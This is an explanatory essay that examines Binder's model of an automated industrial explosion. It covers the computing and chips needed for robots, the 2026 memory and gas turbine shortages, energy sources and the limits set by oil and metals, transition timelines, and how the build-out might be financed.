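Binder's growth rates come from broad groups of industries, so they might not reflect a shortage of a single product. Advanced chips, electricity and oil are the most likely to run short. Memory chips and gas turbines are already scarce in late 2026, and their makers will need years to catch up. Binder estimates that copper and iron would slow growth very little, though opening enough mines could take longer than Binder assumes. But oil would run out, and switching to solar power and batteries would lengthen the doubling time from 11 months to about 18.

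### Computing for 100 million robots

Binder assumes that the AI system controlling a robot runs in a data centre and uses a quadrillion calculations a second (1 PFLOP/s) while the robot is working. Each of his $425,000 servers provides 30 PFLOP/s and draws 12 kilowatts. If 100 million robots worked around the clock, they would need:

100 million / 30 = 3.3 million servers

3.3 million × $425,000 = $1.4 trillion

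3.3 million × 12 kW = 40 gigawatts (GW)

That is about $14,000 per robot, or just under half the $30,000 that Binder assumes for the body. If the robots took turns, each working only 2,000 hours a year as a person does, 130 of them could share a server. The total would fall to about 770,000 servers, which would cost $330 billion and need 9 GW. But the robots would do only a quarter of the work, so sharing servers doesn't make an hour of work cheaper.

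The table varies the computing per robot by a factor of ten in each direction and compares it with current AI chip sales. *Thoughts on the AI buildout*, an essay on the Dwarkesh Podcast's website, puts the 2025 revenue of Nvidia, the largest seller, at about $200 billion. At Binder's price of $275,000 per server for the hardware alone, that revenue would buy about 730,000 servers.

| Computing per robot | Servers | Cost | Power | Years of Nvidia's 2025 sales |
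|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 PFLOP/s | 330,000 | $140 billion | 4 GW | 0.5 |
| 1 PFLOP/s | 3.3 million | $1.4 trillion | 40 GW | 4.6 |
| 10 PFLOP/s | 33 million | $14 trillion | 400 GW | 46 |

The last column makes the chip supply look worse than it is, because AI chip output has been doubling roughly every year. If that continued, the chips made in 2026 and 2027 would be enough for the middle row, and the industry would have made enough for the bottom row sometime in 2030. Until then, robots would probably be scarcer than chips. Even ten million humanoids a year, the top of Denain and Rivière's plausible range for 2030, would need only 330,000 new servers a year at 1 PFLOP/s per robot.

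Robot operators would have to compete with other buyers for those servers. On Binder's figures, a server could run 30 robots that do $7.9 million of work a year, or replace 130 office workers who cost $9.1 million a year. Companies using servers for office work could therefore pay at least as much for the chips. The number of servers needed could also be noticeably higher, because the 30 PFLOP/s is a peak rate that AI models rarely reach in practice. Newer chips would reduce that number.

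*The AI Industrial Explosion* leaves out chips inside robots. Most mobile robots would probably need one, because a robot carrying a crate has to stop safely if it loses its connection, and a controller that sends 50 commands a second can't wait long for a reply from a distant data centre.

The size of today's robot models gives a very rough idea of what the chip would have to do. The networks from Physical Intelligence have nearly five billion parameters. Such a network does about two calculations per parameter for each small piece of input, and three camera images plus an instruction might come to 1,000 pieces. If the robot looked again ten times a second:

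5 billion × 2 × 1,000 = 10 trillion calculations per look

10 trillion × 10 = 100 trillion a second, or 0.1 PFLOP/s

The chip would therefore do about a tenth of the computing that Binder assumes, and a larger model in the data centre could do the planning. If the chip and its memory cost $2,000, equipping 100 million robots would cost $200 billion, as much as Nvidia's revenue in 2025. Robots can't easily share these chips, so each would sit idle while its robot was charging or under repair. A robot arm bolted to a factory floor could avoid the cost of its own chip by using a server in the same building.

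### Could chip production keep up?

A commenter on the first part of Binder's series suggested that leading-edge chips might be the slowest part of the physical economy to double. The commenter didn't expect this to prevent a fairly fast industrial explosion, but thought doubling production every year with current technology could be difficult.

Binder, who posts as djbinder, gave two reasons to doubt that chips would run short. First, chips make up a small share of the capital an automated economy needs, even on pessimistic assumptions about their cost. Second, if fabs take a long time to build, the economy can compensate by building more of them at once. He added that his estimate was for an economy already reorganised for growth.

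He seems to be right that the economy could afford enough fabs. *Thoughts on the AI buildout* estimates that making the chips behind Nvidia's $200 billion of revenue in 2025 used up only about $6 billion of TSMC's investment in fabs, even if the fabs lose all their value in five years. If buyers had to pay for ten times as much fab capacity to get the same chips, their bill would rise by $54 billion, or 27%. They would surely pay that if the chips ran profitable robots.

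Building more fabs at once can also make up for long delays, at least in an economy that is already growing steadily. If the economy doubled every 14 months and a fab took three and a half years to reach full output, chipmakers would always have to start building enough fabs to meet about eight times the current demand (e^(0.59 × 3.5) = 7.9). Fabs are a small enough part of the economy that it could bear the cost, provided the forecasts were right.

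Binder doesn't explain in his reply how chipmakers would get to that position. They can't start eight times as many advanced fabs today, because ASML plans to raise its output of EUV machines by only about 30% a year. The commenter made much the same point in response, and suggested that chips might become the limit after several doublings rather than at the first. Binder conceded that he hadn't investigated chips in detail and that the problem could be hidden in his tables, which group fabs with other electronics makers.

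Another post, *why agi may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing*, argues that even a very capable AI couldn't do much about yield, because engineers have to run real wafers to discover how thousands of manufacturing steps interact. That is a good reason to expect slow progress on each new process, but it matters less for copies of a working fab.

Better software could help more than faster construction. At the slow end of Forethought's estimate, the efficiency of AI algorithms would double every year. If chip production also grew by 30% a year, chipmakers could supply enough chips for 1.3 × 2 = 2.6 times as many robots each year as the year before. That is faster than Binder's automated economy would grow in most of his cases. Only the most advanced chips need EUV machines, so production of the chips that control motors and manage power could expand separately.

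Chips would therefore be a lasting limit only if software stopped improving or robots needed far more computing than Binder assumes. He accepts that a thousandfold higher computing cost could slow growth sharply, but expects the slowdown to be brief. For the first few years, chip supply depends mostly on factories that companies have already started, as the memory market shows.

### The memory shortage of 2026

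Demand from AI data centres has caused a severe shortage of DRAM, the main kind of working memory. In the third quarter of 2026, DRAM makers' revenue was 369% higher than a year earlier, at nearly $200 billion, while shipments rose by only about 4%, according to TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets*. The average price must therefore have risen to about four and a half times its earlier level:

4.69 / 1.04 = 4.5

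The memory chip shortage is close to a real test of how fast chipmakers can respond when customers will pay almost anything, and they could hardly respond in the first year. Hindustan Times' *The Mad Dash For Memory Chips* reports that the shortage should last at least until new factories open in 2028. Counterpoint Research expects DRAM capacity to grow by 50% between 2026 and 2028, or 22% a year, a rate that doubles capacity in about three and a half years. The Korean company SK Hynix has sold all its DRAM through 2029 and expects supply to stay short through 2030.

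AI chips make the problem worse because they need high-bandwidth memory, a fast kind of DRAM that competes with other DRAM for the same wafers. A Samsung executive told Reuters that high-bandwidth memory made up about 20% of DRAM production in 2026 and could reach nearly 30% in 2027, according to Engadget's *There is no end in sight for the GPU supply problem*. AI data centres are on course to use about 70% of all DRAM in 2026, which leaves less for everyone else. Motorola, for instance, halved the storage in its latest Edge phone and still raised the price.

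Memory makers have reason to expand cautiously because they have been through many gluts. Howell (2026), in *Beyond the Memory Cycle*, a CSIS analysis, raises the possibility that overcapacity will follow this shortage too. Customers are now taking on some of that risk by signing contracts for up to five years and paying 25 to 30% in advance. Some also share the cost of new factories. Robot buyers could do the same, but would probably have to commit years before they needed the chips.

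High memory prices alone wouldn't stop anyone from building robots. At one byte per parameter, a five-billion-parameter network needs about five gigabytes, less memory than many phones have. Even at today's prices, that is a small part of the cost of a $30,000 robot. But a small robot company might still be unable to buy any. The head of the memory company Team Group warned that the memory crisis could reach a point where "even money can't buy goods", according to Tom's Hardware's *Team Group CEO warns memory crisis could reach point*.

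### How long new power takes

The servers for 100 million robots would use 40 GW. The robots' bodies would draw another 100 GW if they all worked at once at one kilowatt each, for a total of 140 GW. According to an estimate in cash.ch's *Flugzeugtriebwerke für KI*, makers of gas turbines can produce 60 to 70 GW of capacity a year. Supplying the robots would therefore take at least two years of their entire output, leaving nothing for other customers or for the factories where the robots worked.

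Those other customers have already booked gas turbine production years ahead. GE Vernova had a backlog of 116 GW in July and was taking reservations for 2031 (Martucci 2026, *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW*). Siemens Energy quotes lead times of three years or more (Penrod 2026, *Siemens’ gas turbine backlog nears 70 GW as company expands manufacturing*). Together, the two companies' backlogs equal nearly three years of world gas turbine production.

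The average American buyer now waits about six years for a gas turbine, according to an analyst at the consultancy Wood Mackenzie quoted by cash.ch. In 2021 the wait was about two years, according to The Vanguard USA's *Oak Ridge report puts gas turbine waits past five years*. Most of the wait is time spent in a queue rather than manufacturing time. An automated economy with plenty of money could pay to move to the front, but it would be taking turbines from other buyers.

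To add more, manufacturers have to expand, which they are doing slowly. Analysts at the bank Jefferies expect capacity to reach 87 GW a year by 2028 and 111 GW by 2030, still short of the 129 GW they expect customers to want. Starting from 65 GW, capacity would grow about 14% a year, doubling every five years. Rising prices give manufacturers a good reason to expand faster. ServerNews' *Портфолио заказаов GE Vernova достигло $197 млрд* reports that GE Vernova expects its average price per kilowatt to be nearly 50% higher in 2026 than in 2025. But the turbines need special alloys and precision castings, and The Vanguard USA reports that the industry is short of people with the skills to make them. AI-directed workers could help with the skills shortage.

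Companies in a hurry are buying smaller turbines, which take 18 to 36 months to get. Crusoe, which builds AI data centres, ordered 13 turbines based on aircraft engines, totalling 650 megawatts. Some developers put more than 100 small turbines on one site. The market for used turbines is also busy, but there are probably too few of them to make much difference.

A power plant or factory also has to connect to the grid. A typical American power project completed in 2023 took nearly five years from its connection request to the start of operation, according to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. A developer can avoid much of this delay by building the power plant next to the factory, but still needs transformers. Siemens Energy plans to expand its transformer capacity by only 50% by 2030.

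A large solar farm usually takes a year or two to build once it has its permits and grid connection. Nuclear plants take far longer. The two newest American reactors, at Vogtle in Georgia, each took more than ten years from the start of construction to commercial operation, although builders in China are much faster.

Binder's own model of the transition from today's economy, in an August 2026 article, allows for some of this. In the model, electricity generation takes about four years to double and another two to double again. With turbine capacity growing at 14% a year, most of the new power would have to come from other sources. Solar panels seem the best candidate because developers can install them quickly.

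### Growth without fossil fuels

An automated economy might give up fossil fuels because of their effect on the climate or because oil ran short. To see how this would affect growth, Binder replaced fossil fuels with electricity in his tables. He assumed that one unit of electricity does the work of three units of fuel, since electric motors waste much less energy than engines. Total electricity use then rises by 42%. The table shows the results with projected costs for 2030 and a grid that relies on a single energy source.

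| Energy supply | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Fossil fuels, as now | 0.79 | 11 months |
| Solar without storage | 0.68 | 12 months |
| Wind | 0.65 | 13 months |
| Fossil fuels, with five times the capital cost for oil and gas | 0.58 | 14 months |
| Nuclear | 0.50 | 17 months |
| Solar with four hours of batteries | 0.45 | 18 months |

Solar power slows growth because almost all of its cost comes at the start. A solar farm needs no fuel, but it needs much more equipment for each unit of electricity than a gas plant, which is fairly cheap to build and then burns fuel for decades. The solar equipment takes decades to pay off, which is too long in an economy that doubles every year.

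These rates don't include construction lags. Under the formula g = a × e^(−gT), an average delay of six months reduces the rate for solar and batteries from 0.45 to 0.37, a doubling time of 22 months. This fits Binder's later statement that an electrified economy would double in closer to two years than one.

Delays matter even more for nuclear power. If a reactor takes ten years to build, the average dollar is spent about five years before it opens. In an economy that grows at 0.50 a year, the same money invested elsewhere would have grown by a factor of e^(0.5 × 5) ≈ 12 by then. For a solar farm built in a year, the factor is only about 1.3. Nuclear's small advantage in the table would therefore disappear unless builders became much faster.

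Another commenter pointed out that the solar estimate's four hours of batteries aren't nearly enough for a reliable supply, and Binder agreed. In the table, adding four hours of storage lengthens the doubling time by about six months. If every further four hours added as much, the doubling time with 12 hours of storage would be about two and a half years. This is probably too pessimistic, because wind also blows at night and some factories could run only in daylight, but it shows how much the doubling time depends on the cost of storage.

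### How fast could solar power reproduce itself?

In the fourth part of his series, Binder uses energy payback times to examine whether better technology could remove this limit. He calculates that, with solar power at today's standards, the electricity industry takes 1.6 years to produce the electricity needed to double itself, including the electricity used to make steel, machines and other inputs. That limits growth to the inverse of that time, about 0.64 a year. No other industry in his comparison sets such a tight limit.

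Binder then designs a solar power system that uses as little material as possible. Today's panels last about 25 years, and most of their weight is material that protects them. An economy that doubles every few months could use panels that last only one year. Binder's panel is a thin plastic film, like the sheeting farmers lay over soil, and weighs about 100 grams per square metre. Steel staples hold it to the ground.

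At a sunny site, sunlight averages 200 watts per square metre over day and night. If the panel converts 25% of it and loses a fifth of the result to dust, heat and wiring, it delivers:

200 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 40 watts per square metre

Making a square metre takes about 4.1 million joules, and one watt is one joule per second, so:

4.1 million / 40 = about 102,000 seconds, or 28 hours

Including cables and converters, the payback time is 1.7 days. With storage and a 1,000-kilometre power line, it is about ten days. For storage, Binder chose iron-air batteries, which release energy by letting iron rust. They lose nearly half the energy put into them but consist mostly of iron ore, which takes very little energy to produce.

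Building the factories that make all this also takes energy, and a fast-growing economy has little time to spread that energy over their output. For example, an aluminium smelting cell must run for 16 days to process as much energy as went into building it. After adding up this energy for 36 processes and accounting for delays in construction and supply, Binder finds that the system with a long power line and storage could double in about 16 days.

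Several parts of the design are unproven. The panel relies on perovskites, a class of light-absorbing crystals that nobody yet makes at that scale for this purpose. Researchers have tested one of the battery's catalysts for only hundreds of hours. Binder also used an AI model to design the system and to estimate how light each factory could be. But even if the system took ten times as long to double, it would do so in a little over five months, which is still faster than most estimates for the rest of the economy.

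The calculation doesn't predict how fast anyone will build such a system, and it gives little information about the rest of industry. When Binder makes energy free in his tables, the maximum growth rate rises only from 1.15 to about 1.5 a year, because steel and machine tools then limit growth. Both rates leave out equipment that exists only to serve human workers.

### Copper and iron

Miners take the best deposits first, so a larger economy has to use poorer ones. *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates how much more capital miners and drillers would need to produce each tonne of metal or unit of fuel in an economy two, five or ten times the present size.

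| Material | 2× economy | 5× economy | 10× economy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iron | 1.0× | 1.2× | 1.4× |
| Aluminium | 1.0× | 1.2× | 1.4× |
| Copper | 1.4× | 2.0× | 3.3× |
| Nickel | 1.5× | 2.5× | 4.0× |
| Dysprosium, used in magnets | 1.7× | 4.0× | 7.0× |
| Coal | 1.5× | 2.5× | 4× |
| Natural gas | 1.3× | about 2× | 3–4× |
| Oil | about 2× | not possible | not possible |

The copper figures follow from the share of metal in the ore. Miners now dig ore with about 0.5% copper. If the ore contained only half as much, they would have to dig and crush twice as much rock for each tonne of metal. Binder expects the poorest ore in use to fall to about 0.25% copper in an economy five times as large and to 0.15% in one ten times as large:

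0.5 / 0.25 = 2.0

0.5 / 0.15 = 3.3

The grade of copper ore can't go much lower without a different extraction method. Below about 0.1%, copper no longer forms its own mineral grains. Its atoms are scattered through ordinary rock, and extracting them could take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy.

Manufacturers would probably switch from copper to aluminium before then. An aluminium cable needs about 1.6 times the cross-sectional area of a copper one to carry the same current, but it weighs half as much, and most overhead power lines already use aluminium. Iron is a much smaller problem because it is common, and even the poorest iron ores in use contain about half as much metal as the best.

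Higher metal costs would have little effect on growth because mining is only about 1% of output. Binder estimates that the cost increases for all metals together would reduce the growth rate by about 0.02 a year, from 0.79 to about 0.77, which would lengthen the doubling time by roughly a week.

### Why oil is different

Most of the copper people have mined is still in wires and machines, but they have burned nearly all the oil they have extracted. Binder estimates that the world has used 1,572 billion barrels of oil and can still recover about 1,500 billion. Roughly a third of past use, about 500 billion barrels, went into building today's factories, roads and equipment. Building as much again would take another 500 billion, and vehicles, heating and chemical plants would use more in the meantime, bringing the total to 700 to 1,000 billion.

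The remaining oil could therefore support one doubling but hardly a second. Binder writes in his main text that a fourfold economy would largely exhaust the reserves, but in his appendix he puts the limit at about twofold. The difference seems to come from the oil burned while the economy grows. Just building three more copies of today's capital stock would take 3 × 500 = 1,500 billion barrels, which is all the oil that is left.

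Oil and gas are also by far the largest part of mining. If the capital needed to extract them doubled, the growth rate would fall from 0.79 to 0.73. With five times the capital it would be 0.58, and with ten times it would be 0.41, which means doubling every 20 months. Solar power with batteries would then allow faster growth, even at Binder's 2030 costs.

The limit applies to oil as industry uses it today. Companies already make liquid fuel from coal and natural gas on a commercial scale, and people have used only about 16% of the recoverable gas. Coal would last for many doublings, although burning that much would be disastrous for the climate. An oil shortage would probably lead to a more expensive and mostly electric economy, which would still double in about two years.

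### Could mines open fast enough?

Binder's multipliers measure how much more a tonne of metal would cost, but they leave out how long a new mine takes to open. The International Energy Agency (2021) found in *The Role of Critical Minerals in Clean Energy Transitions* that major mines opened between 2010 and 2019 had taken more than 16 years on average to go from discovery to first production. Exploration and planning took most of that time, and construction took much less. An automated economy could avoid much of the wait by starting with deposits that companies have already explored and expanding existing mines.

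Even so, the amounts are daunting. People have mined about 800 million tonnes of copper in total, and mines now produce 23 million tonnes a year. To duplicate everything that contains copper, the world would need 35 years of mining at the present rate. If mine output instead grew by 0.59 a year, as fast as the rest of Binder's automated economy, it would take:

23 × (e^(0.59t) − 1) / 0.59 = 800, so t = about 5 years

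The first doublings of automated industry would need far less copper than that, because automated industry would start as a small part of the economy and would not need to duplicate the homes and offices that hold much of the existing copper. If each robot contained ten kilograms of copper, 100 million robots would need a million tonnes, or about 16 days of present mine output. Factories and power lines would need much more, and supplying them would become difficult once automated industry approached the size of today's economy. Mining companies would have to start expanding years before then, while the demand was still only a forecast.

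## The capital and years needed to get there from today's economy

Mines are only one of the industries that would have to expand before automated industry could grow at full speed. In Binder's model of the transition, electricity output would take about four years to double even if machines could do every job from today. The start is slow mostly because of what the economy makes now, and how much investors put in at the beginning matters much less.

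### Why growth would start slowly

Most of what Americans produce, such as surgery and films, can't help build a factory. Machinery is about 1% of output today, but it would be about 17% in the mix of industries that would grow fastest. To reach that share, machinery output would have to double about four times relative to the rest of the economy.

Paying machine makers more doesn't solve this, because they need machines too. Suppose they produce $300 billion of machinery a year, and each dollar of yearly output requires a dollar of plant, half of it machines. To double their output, they would need $150 billion of machines, or six months of their output. Power companies, robot makers and mines would get no machines during that time. If those customers kept receiving half the machines, the doubling would take closer to a year.

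### A simple model of the start

Binder's simpler estimate treats automated industry as a separate sector inside today's economy. Its capital, K, reproduces itself at a rate g, the von Neumann growth rate, because the sector reinvests everything it makes. The rest of the economy produces Y a year and gives the sector a share s of it:

dK/dt = gK + sY

If the sector starts with nothing and Y stays constant, the solution is:

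K(t) = (sY / g) × (e^(gt) − 1)

Total output has doubled when the automated sector produces as much as the rest of the economy. If producing a dollar a year takes k dollars of capital, this happens when K = kY. Putting that into the solution gives:

t = ln(1 + gk / s) / g

Binder sets k, the capital-output ratio, to roughly its current US value. With k = 3 and g = 0.6, for example, the formula gives 4.5 years if the sector receives 13% of GDP and 12.5 years if it receives 0.1%. These are close to Binder's results of about five and twelve years.

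The 13% is an upper bound. American private investment is about 18% of GDP, including about 13% of GDP spent on physical things such as buildings, equipment and housing. If all of that 13% went to the automated sector, nobody would build a house or replace a worn-out bus for more than four years, so the rest of the economy would shrink rather than stay constant. A share of a few per cent is more plausible.

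The table uses k = 3 and a US GDP of roughly $30 trillion a year. The last column is the sum of everything the sector receives from outside before total output doubles.

| Share of GDP | Money per year | Years if g = 0.3 | Years if g = 0.6 | Years if g = 0.8 | Total from outside if g = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13% | $3.9 trillion | 6.9 | 4.5 | 3.7 | $18 trillion |
| 1% | $300 billion | 15.0 | 8.7 | 6.9 | $2.6 trillion |
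| 0.1% | $30 billion | 22.7 | 12.5 | 9.7 | $0.4 trillion |

In every row, the sector would end up with about $90 trillion of capital. Even in the top row, outside investors would have supplied only a fifth of that, and the sector would have built the rest itself.

The starting sum matters little because the sector keeps doubling. An automated sector that receives half as much money is half as large at any given time, so it reaches a given size about one doubling time later, or 14 months at g = 0.6. Cutting the sum from 13% of GDP to 0.1% halves it about seven times, which adds about eight years. A slower growth rate causes a longer delay because it lengthens every doubling. At g = 0.3, which is about what Binder gets when people consume as much of the output as they would probably want to, all the times in the table are much longer.

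The bottom row is the least believable, because the model assumes that a tiny automated sector can make everything it needs. In its first year the sector would receive $30 billion, less than the price of two chip fabs like TSMC's second one at Kumamoto. It would have to buy its chips from ordinary companies and sell some of its own products to pay for them. That might work well, but the sector's growth rate would then depend partly on how fast those companies could expand.

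### What happens industry by industry

Binder's more detailed model drops the separate sector and follows 71 American industries, because using all 398 from his earlier calculation made it impractically slow to solve. An imaginary planner decides at every moment how much of each industry's capacity to use and where to build more. No industry can produce more than its plants allow. The planner can build new plants only from the output left after industries have used their materials, replaced worn-out equipment and supplied consumers.

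The planner can't let consumption fall below today's level, and in the basic version consumption doesn't rise either. Net exports also stay fixed, and every industry keeps its present methods except that machines replace the workers.

The planner's final goal hardly affects what to build first. Someone who wanted as many shoes as possible in ten years would first build up machinery, metals and construction, and switch to shoe factories only near the end. Economists call this the turnpike theorem, because a driver on a long trip does best to get onto the motorway quickly and leave it only near the destination, even if the motorway isn't on the direct route.

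In the model, machinery and metals double within months because they start small and the planner diverts so much output to them. Construction takes somewhat longer. Utilities, which are mainly electricity, are the slowest of the industries that growth depends on, because they are already a large part of the economy and each extra unit of power needs a lot of equipment. Since every industry uses energy, Binder treats utilities as the best single measure of how large the economy has become.

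| Utilities output | Free labour, plants run as now | With the cost of robots and computing | Same costs, plants run around the clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice today's | 4.1 years | 4.3 years | 2.4 years |
| Four times | 5.8 years | 6.2 years | 3.8 years |
| Eight times | 7.2 years | 7.7 years | 4.9 years |

The third doubling takes 1.1 to 1.5 years, close to the fastest the model allows. By then, the economy has roughly the right proportions of steelworks, machine shops and power plants, and can grow by making more of each.

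### Delays and saving

The figures above assume that a plant starts working as soon as someone pays for it, and that all growth goes into more plants. Consumption would then stay fixed while investment rose to over 60% of US output by the second year and nearly 90% by the fourth. Binder doubts that any real economy would do this for long, so he also limits the share of output invested and adds a delay between paying for a plant and using it.

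The table gives the years until utilities output reaches two and four times today's level, with plants running around the clock.

| Largest share of output invested | No delay | Six-month delay | One-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% or more | 2.4, then 3.8 | 4.1, then 6.0 | 5.6, then 7.8 |
| 50% | 2.6, then 4.5 | 4.3, then 6.6 | 5.8, then 8.4 |
| 30% | 3.8, then 6.6 | 5.3, then 8.5 | 6.7, then over 10 |

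Saving more than 70% of output hardly speeds growth, because the industries that make machines and buildings can't expand any faster. With no delays, utilities would double in under six years even if people consumed 80% of output. A six-month delay slows the first doubling about as much as cutting investment from 70% of output to 30%.

Binder considers four to five years the most plausible range. He assumes that machines working day and night could build plants quickly, with an average delay of only about four to six months. That seems optimistic for the first few years, because an average delay of six months corresponds to projects that take about a year, and most American factories take longer. A one-year delay seems a safer assumption until automated construction is well established, and it raises the range to 5.6 to 6.7 years.

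The model also starts from a mature automated economy, in which investors already know what to build and machines can already build it. In reality, some trial and error would come first. On the other hand, companies will probably have built many more power plants and robot factories by the time full automation is possible, so the economy wouldn't start from its present state. Binder mentions both problems but doesn't try to estimate which is larger.

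The planner also never builds the wrong plants, whereas companies relying on uncertain forecasts sometimes would. The model's times are therefore probably better read as what a well-coordinated country could achieve than as a forecast of what markets would do.

### How many robots, and could old factories be converted?

The number of robots in the model rises from almost none to about 20 million in the fourth year, and to hundreds of millions by the eighth, if plants run around the clock. After that it doubles about once a year.

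The early part of Binder's projection agrees fairly well with Denain and Rivière's study of robot parts, which uses a very different method. They think that after a sudden rise in demand, suppliers could plausibly make enough reducers for 5 to 15 million humanoids a year by 2030. If makers reached that rate and held it for another year or so, the world would have very roughly 10 to 25 million robots. But that is a world total and Binder's figure is for the United States alone, so his robots arrive faster than this comparison suggests.

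At $30,000 each, 20 million robots would cost $600 billion. This is small compared with the cost of the rest of the build-out, so cheaper robots would do little to shorten the first doubling.

The United States already has about $50 trillion of buildings and equipment. In another version of the model, the planner can tear these down and reuse the pieces, for instance by turning a car factory's building over to robots. Utilities then double at most a few months sooner, even if an unrealistically large share of the old capital is reusable. Most of this capital is in use, so taking it would lower living standards. Much of the rest is in the wrong form. A house, for example, can't be used to make turbines. Letting people postpone buying durable goods also makes almost no difference, because these are less than 2% of consumption.

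Converting car plants, as Tesla has at Fremont, could greatly speed up robot production, but it wouldn't generate any electricity.

### How the sums compare with spending in 2026

Companies already spend amounts that would be enough to start the process in Binder's simple model. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) puts the capital spending of the five largest American technology firms at $380 billion in 2025, with forecasts of roughly double that for 2026. The other amounts below come from Binder's shares of GDP and from the earlier figures for TSMC, Tesla and humanoid shipments.

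| Spending in 2026 | Amount | Share of American GDP |
|---|---|---|
| All American private investment | about $5.4 trillion | 18% |
| The part that goes on buildings and equipment | about $3.9 trillion | 13% |
| Five largest technology firms | about $760 billion | 2.5% |
| TSMC, worldwide | $60–64 billion | 0.2% |
| Tesla, for robots, robotaxis and other hardware | over $25 billion | just under 0.1% |
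| 50,000 humanoids at $30,000 each | $1.5 billion | 0.005% |

If an automated sector received 2.5% of GDP a year, total output would double in about seven years at g = 0.6, according to the simple formula. Technology firms' current spending would therefore be enough to start a rapid build-out, provided machines could do all the work and the firms spent the money on the right things.

Technology firms now invest mostly in data centres, and spending on robots is tiny by comparison. In Binder's fastest-growing economy, data centres are a far smaller part of output than construction and machinery. A company that wanted to prepare for automated industry would buy machine tools, transformers and steelworks, but few technology firms have a reason to do that yet. Some of the present spending would carry over, since data centres need power plants and robots would need chips.

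Investing more at the start would help only as long as there were machines to buy. Doubling the share from 2.5% to 5% would save about a year in the simple model. But if everyone tried to double their orders at once, machine makers would mostly raise their prices.

### Who would pay, and what would happen to prices

Binder expects investors to outbid other buyers for machinery and construction workers, because an automated factory would cost little more than an ordinary one and would need no staff. Physical goods would become more expensive at first. Owners of idle factories would reopen them, and more people might go into factory work while the boom lasted. Goods would become cheap only once the new plants were running.

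Prices could rise sharply, as they did for memory chips in 2026. If machines and buildings cost twice as much, 13% of GDP would buy what 6.5% buys now, and the first doubling in the simple model would take about 13 months longer.

Companies that paid those prices would be taking a considerable risk. Wachter and Wachter warn that the five technology firms could go bankrupt unless their expected profits grow in line with their spending. An investor in robot factories would face the same danger, since a factory that opened after the boom would have to sell its robots for much less than planned.

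A factory can remain useful even if its investors lose money. *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"* (Caballero, 2026) models an economy that can settle at a low or a high level of capital, and that moves from low to high only if investors are too optimistic for a while. If they install enough capital before they recognize their mistake, the economy stays at the high level even though share prices fall; otherwise, it drops back. In Caballero's account of the successful case, the owners of capital pay for the boom and take the losses, while workers end up with higher wages but a smaller share of income.

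In Binder's model, a planner orders the plants. Real companies have to persuade investors to pay for them years before anyone knows how well the robots will work, so an overvalued stock market could speed up an industrial explosion.

### Would interest rates rise or fall?

As long as capital could reproduce itself in a year or two, interest rates would probably rise a great deal. Nobody would lend money at 5% if they could buy machines that earned 30%. *Tracking the economic singularity*, a monthly set of indicators from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, also says that rates would probably rise a lot throughout such a transition.

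High interest rates would shift some resources from houses and consumer goods to factories, as the planner would. At 30% interest, a family that borrowed $300,000 for a house would owe $90,000 in interest in the first year. Few people would borrow on those terms, so builders would build fewer houses and have more time to build factories. People with savings would have a strong reason to keep them invested and put off buying a new car.

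The return on machines would still be lower than their physical growth rate if their price were falling. Suppose a $100 machine produces $50 of goods in a year, after running costs and repairs, but by then a new machine costs only $70. The owner has gained only $20, because the machine has lost $30 in value. Since machines should become cheaper once production has caught up, interest rates might never approach the 60% or so that Binder's growth rates seem to imply.

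Caballero instead expects interest rates to fall in the long run. In his model, AI shifts income from workers to the owners of capital, who save a larger share of it and so have more to lend as their wealth grows. Both forecasts could be right at different times, with high rates while factories are scarce and lower rates afterwards.

They could also conflict, depending on whether investors run out of worthwhile investments. Workers earn more in Caballero's high-capital economy, which suggests that people are still scarce and that extra machines eventually have too few people to work with. In Binder's economy, machines can do every job, so a shortage of workers doesn't limit the value of extra machines, and returns could stay high through many doublings.

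### When automation could fund itself

At first, some of the money would come from workers' pensions and savings. If robots then took their jobs, these workers would have less to save. Edhan and Hellman (2026) ask when automation could continue without that money in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, a draft dated 6 October. They note that very rapid automation could undermine itself by reducing wages, and therefore savings, before the machines earned enough to replace the lost savings.

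They divide income between ordinary capital, human workers and "artificial labour", meaning AI systems and robots that do people's work but that somebody can own and multiply like any other machine. Breakaway happens when the saving out of the two kinds of machine income covers the whole cost of continuing:

surplus = saving from capital income + saving from artificial labour's income − investment needed

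The investment needed includes replacing worn-out machines, maintaining the AI's abilities and automating more tasks. The invented numbers below show an economy before and after it reaches breakaway. In this example, the owners of capital and artificial labour save half their income, and workers save a tenth of theirs.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Total output | 100 | 97 |
| Income of ordinary capital | 30 | 29 |
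| Income of artificial labour | 10 | 25 |
| Wages | 60 | 43 |
| Owners' saving | 20 | 27 |
| Workers' saving | 6 | 4.3 |
| Investment needed | 24 | 26 |
| Surplus without workers' saving | −4 | +1 |

Output has fallen slightly in this example, perhaps because companies automated some tasks that people did better. Automation has still become self-financing, because income has moved from workers to the owners of machines. Edhan and Hellman consider it one of their main results that automation can get closer to funding itself even when it makes the economy less productive.

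The result is correct, but the surplus measures who pays for investment, not how much there is to invest. If the workers in the example had also saved half their income, total saving would have fallen from 50 to 48.5, so the economy would have had less to invest after passing breakaway than before.

An economy could also reach breakaway and then lose it. In Edhan and Hellman's main example, automating tasks at a steady pace costs more as fewer tasks remain. It costs five times as much when 90% of tasks are automated as when half are, and at 99% it costs ten times as much as at 90%. Breakaway lasts only if each step brings in enough extra saving to cover the higher cost of the next, or if the pace slows near the end.

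What happens to workers' savings depends on how easily AI can replace people. If capital earns a third of all income, adding artificial labour lowers total wages in this model when the elasticity of substitution between people and AI is above 3. (An elasticity of 3 means that if human labour becomes 1% more expensive relative to AI, companies use about 3% less of it relative to AI.) Below 3, adding artificial labour raises total wages, so workers could keep helping to pay for it. Investors who expected wages to fall might well stop relying on workers' money while it was still useful to them.

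Edhan and Hellman's paper is theoretical and gives no date for breakaway, but Binder's simple model gives a rough estimate of when outside money would stop being essential. The automated sector's own investment, gK, overtakes the outside money, sY, after ln 2 / g years. At g = 0.6 that is 14 months, regardless of s. If the sector received 13% of GDP for one year and then nothing, total output would still double in 5.7 years instead of 4.5.

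That depends on the owners reinvesting everything. If they consumed enough to bring g down to 0.3, stopping the outside money after a year would delay the doubling from 6.9 years to about 11. A government worried about falling wages might tax the machines and pay the money out to people who had lost their jobs, and most of them would presumably spend it. This would slow the build-out, but many more people would benefit during it.

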